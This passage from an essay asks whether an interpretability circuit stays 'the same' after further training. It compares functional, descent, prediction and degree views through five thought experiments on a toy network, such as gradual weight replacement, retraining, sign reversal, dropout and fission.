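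Some people don't know in advance what they will need to predict, such as a safety auditor who wants assurance about situations that nobody has thought of yet. No criterion supports all the predictions that the others support, so the auditor has to test several instead of giving priority to the one that supports the most.

Another response is to give up on persistence and run circuit discovery again on every new model. Trott considers this for the case where the process is fully automated. He argues that researchers with thousands of separate analyses would still need a common way to describe how the models resemble each other. They would also have to run a full analysis of each model, which showing that a circuit persists is meant to avoid.

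### The degree view

The degree view borrows from debates about personal identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses "the persistence question" for the question of what a person's identity over time consists in. Reductionists answer it in terms of other facts, such as continuity of body or memory. On the rival "simple view", identity doesn't consist in any such facts. Some people find the simple view attractive for persons because it seems that there must be an answer to whether *I* will wake up tomorrow. Attention heads don't prompt a similar intuition. If a researcher knows how far the weights moved, which heads kept their roles and which inputs get the same answers, it is hard to see what else there could be to discover.

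This view also has difficulties, because there is no single scale of survival. In Goat, for example, retention of the Llama circuit was 75% and its faithfulness was 89%. We have no rule for combining these figures, so "the circuit mostly survived" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale.

A supporter of the descent view could also argue that some facts about identity are not a matter of degree. For example, head 13 in layer 15 of Goat is the same head as the one at that address in Llama, however much it has changed. That is true, but it is a fact about a component, already on the researcher's list, and it doesn't imply that the circuit is the same.

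Developers have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep using an old safety probe. The view that sameness comes in degrees allows for a cut-off, but developers should set it according to the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. The cut-off is then a practical choice, and nobody should present it as a discovery about the circuit.

### Five cases

Thought experiments can separate function, weights and history more cleanly than real training does. In each case below, further training changes the threshold network. The last two columns give the prediction view's answer.

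| case | functional view | descent view | prediction that holds | prediction that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every weight replaced gradually | same | same | the answer to every *x* | setting *h1* to 3 at *x* = 0.5 gives 3 |
| *h1* erased and retrained | same | same address, but nothing inherited | whatever the retraining covered | any side job it left out |
| *h1* inherited, job reversed | different | same | *h1* responds to numbers above 1 | patching *h1* in from *x* = 2 raises the answer |
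| circuit drops out and returns | same, then absent, then same | same throughout | raising *s* restores the answers | during the gap, the answer at *x* = 2 is 1 |
| two matching circuits | both the same kind | only the pair at the old addresses | the answer to every *x* | removing *h1* at *x* = 2 gives 0 |

**Gradual replacement.** Plutarch, in a passage reprinted in *The Ship of Theseus*, describes how the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and how philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Suppose each round of training multiplies the units' incoming weights and constants by about 1.07 and divides their outgoing weights by the same amount. After ten rounds the network has become the rescaled version. All six weights differ from the originals, but every answer is unchanged. Each version has a cosine of 0.998 with the one before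 it. Nerve cells may allow similar changes. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes that, for single neurons, researchers have shown that parameter sets giving the same activity are connected, meaning one can change into another step by step.

The functional and descent views give the same answer here, but a tool that writes a fixed value into *h1* would now produce half the expected effect, because the outgoing weight is 0.5. The functional view also has trouble if the function drifts. If the thresholds rose by 0.01 in each of 100 rounds, the answer at *x* = 2 would fall from 1 to 0, but no single round would clearly have ended the circuit. Someone who requires an exact match would have to say that the first round ended it, while someone who holds the degree view doesn't have to pick a round.

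Suppose a developer overwrites the weights of *h1* with random numbers, then trains the network until *h1* detects numbers above 1 again. Like the replacement copy of the novel, the new *h1* is the same kind of thing as the old one, but its link to the old weights is broken. Under the theory of character identity mechanisms, *h1* might still count as the same part, because an animal's limbs also form anew in each generation.

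If the retrained weights matched the old ones exactly, no experiment on the network could reveal that anyone had erased them. The descent view would then draw a distinction that didn't affect any prediction about the network. An exact match is very unlikely in a language model, because an attention head often contributes to several tasks, and retraining on one of them gives no reason to expect the head to recover its role in the others.

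Suppose training changes the outgoing weight of *h1* from 1 to -1. The unit still detects numbers above 1, but it now lowers the answer, so the network gives -1 at *x* = 2. Similarly, when Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers, its name-copying heads began to promote the wrong name. The descent view treats *h1* like a bat's wing, an inherited structure with a new use. This helps someone looking for the change, because it directs them to a unit they already understand. But anyone who assumed *h1* still had its old role would get the sign of its effect wrong.

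If *s* falls to 0.3 and later returns to 1, the circuit stops producing an answer at *x* = 2 and then starts again. The heads that left and rejoined the circuit in the reinforcement-learning study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues may be a real example. On the functional view, the circuit goes out of existence for those inputs and then comes back. That is odd if the circuit is a particular thing but normal if it is a kind. The same puzzle arises when a repairer takes a clock apart and reassembles it.

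The descent view avoids the gap, since the units' weights never changed. It also gives a reason to expect a quick recovery, which behaviour during that period would not give on its own.

Suppose training copies *h1* and *h2* to a second pair of units and halves all four outgoing weights. The network's answers don't change, and each pair carries out the old algorithm at half strength. The two pairs can't both be identical to the old circuit, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are in different places in the network. Philosophers call the equivalent case for persons fission.

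On the descent view, the pair at the old positions can count as the old circuit. Suppose a later round of training deletes that pair and doubles the outgoing weights of the other. The remaining pair now has exactly the old circuit's weights and gives the same answers. If it wasn't the old circuit before the deletion, it is strange to say that deleting the other pair turned it into the old circuit. If we say it still isn't the old circuit, that again makes no difference to what we can predict from the network as it now stands.

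Derek Parfit concluded from fission that identity isn't what matters in a person's survival. His conclusion is easier to accept for circuits, because no person's survival is at stake. In the version with four units, removing either pair at *x* = 2 leaves 0.5, removing both leaves 0, and a probe reading the sum works as before. Deciding which pair is the old circuit would add nothing to those predictions.

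The five cases support combining the prediction and degree views. In most of them, a researcher could clearly decide whether the circuit is the same by either function or descent, but would still need to know which properties had survived to predict what the network does. Descent is still the best guide to where to look in a tuned model, and a shared function is often the reason for looking, but neither has priority over the other criteria when they conflict.
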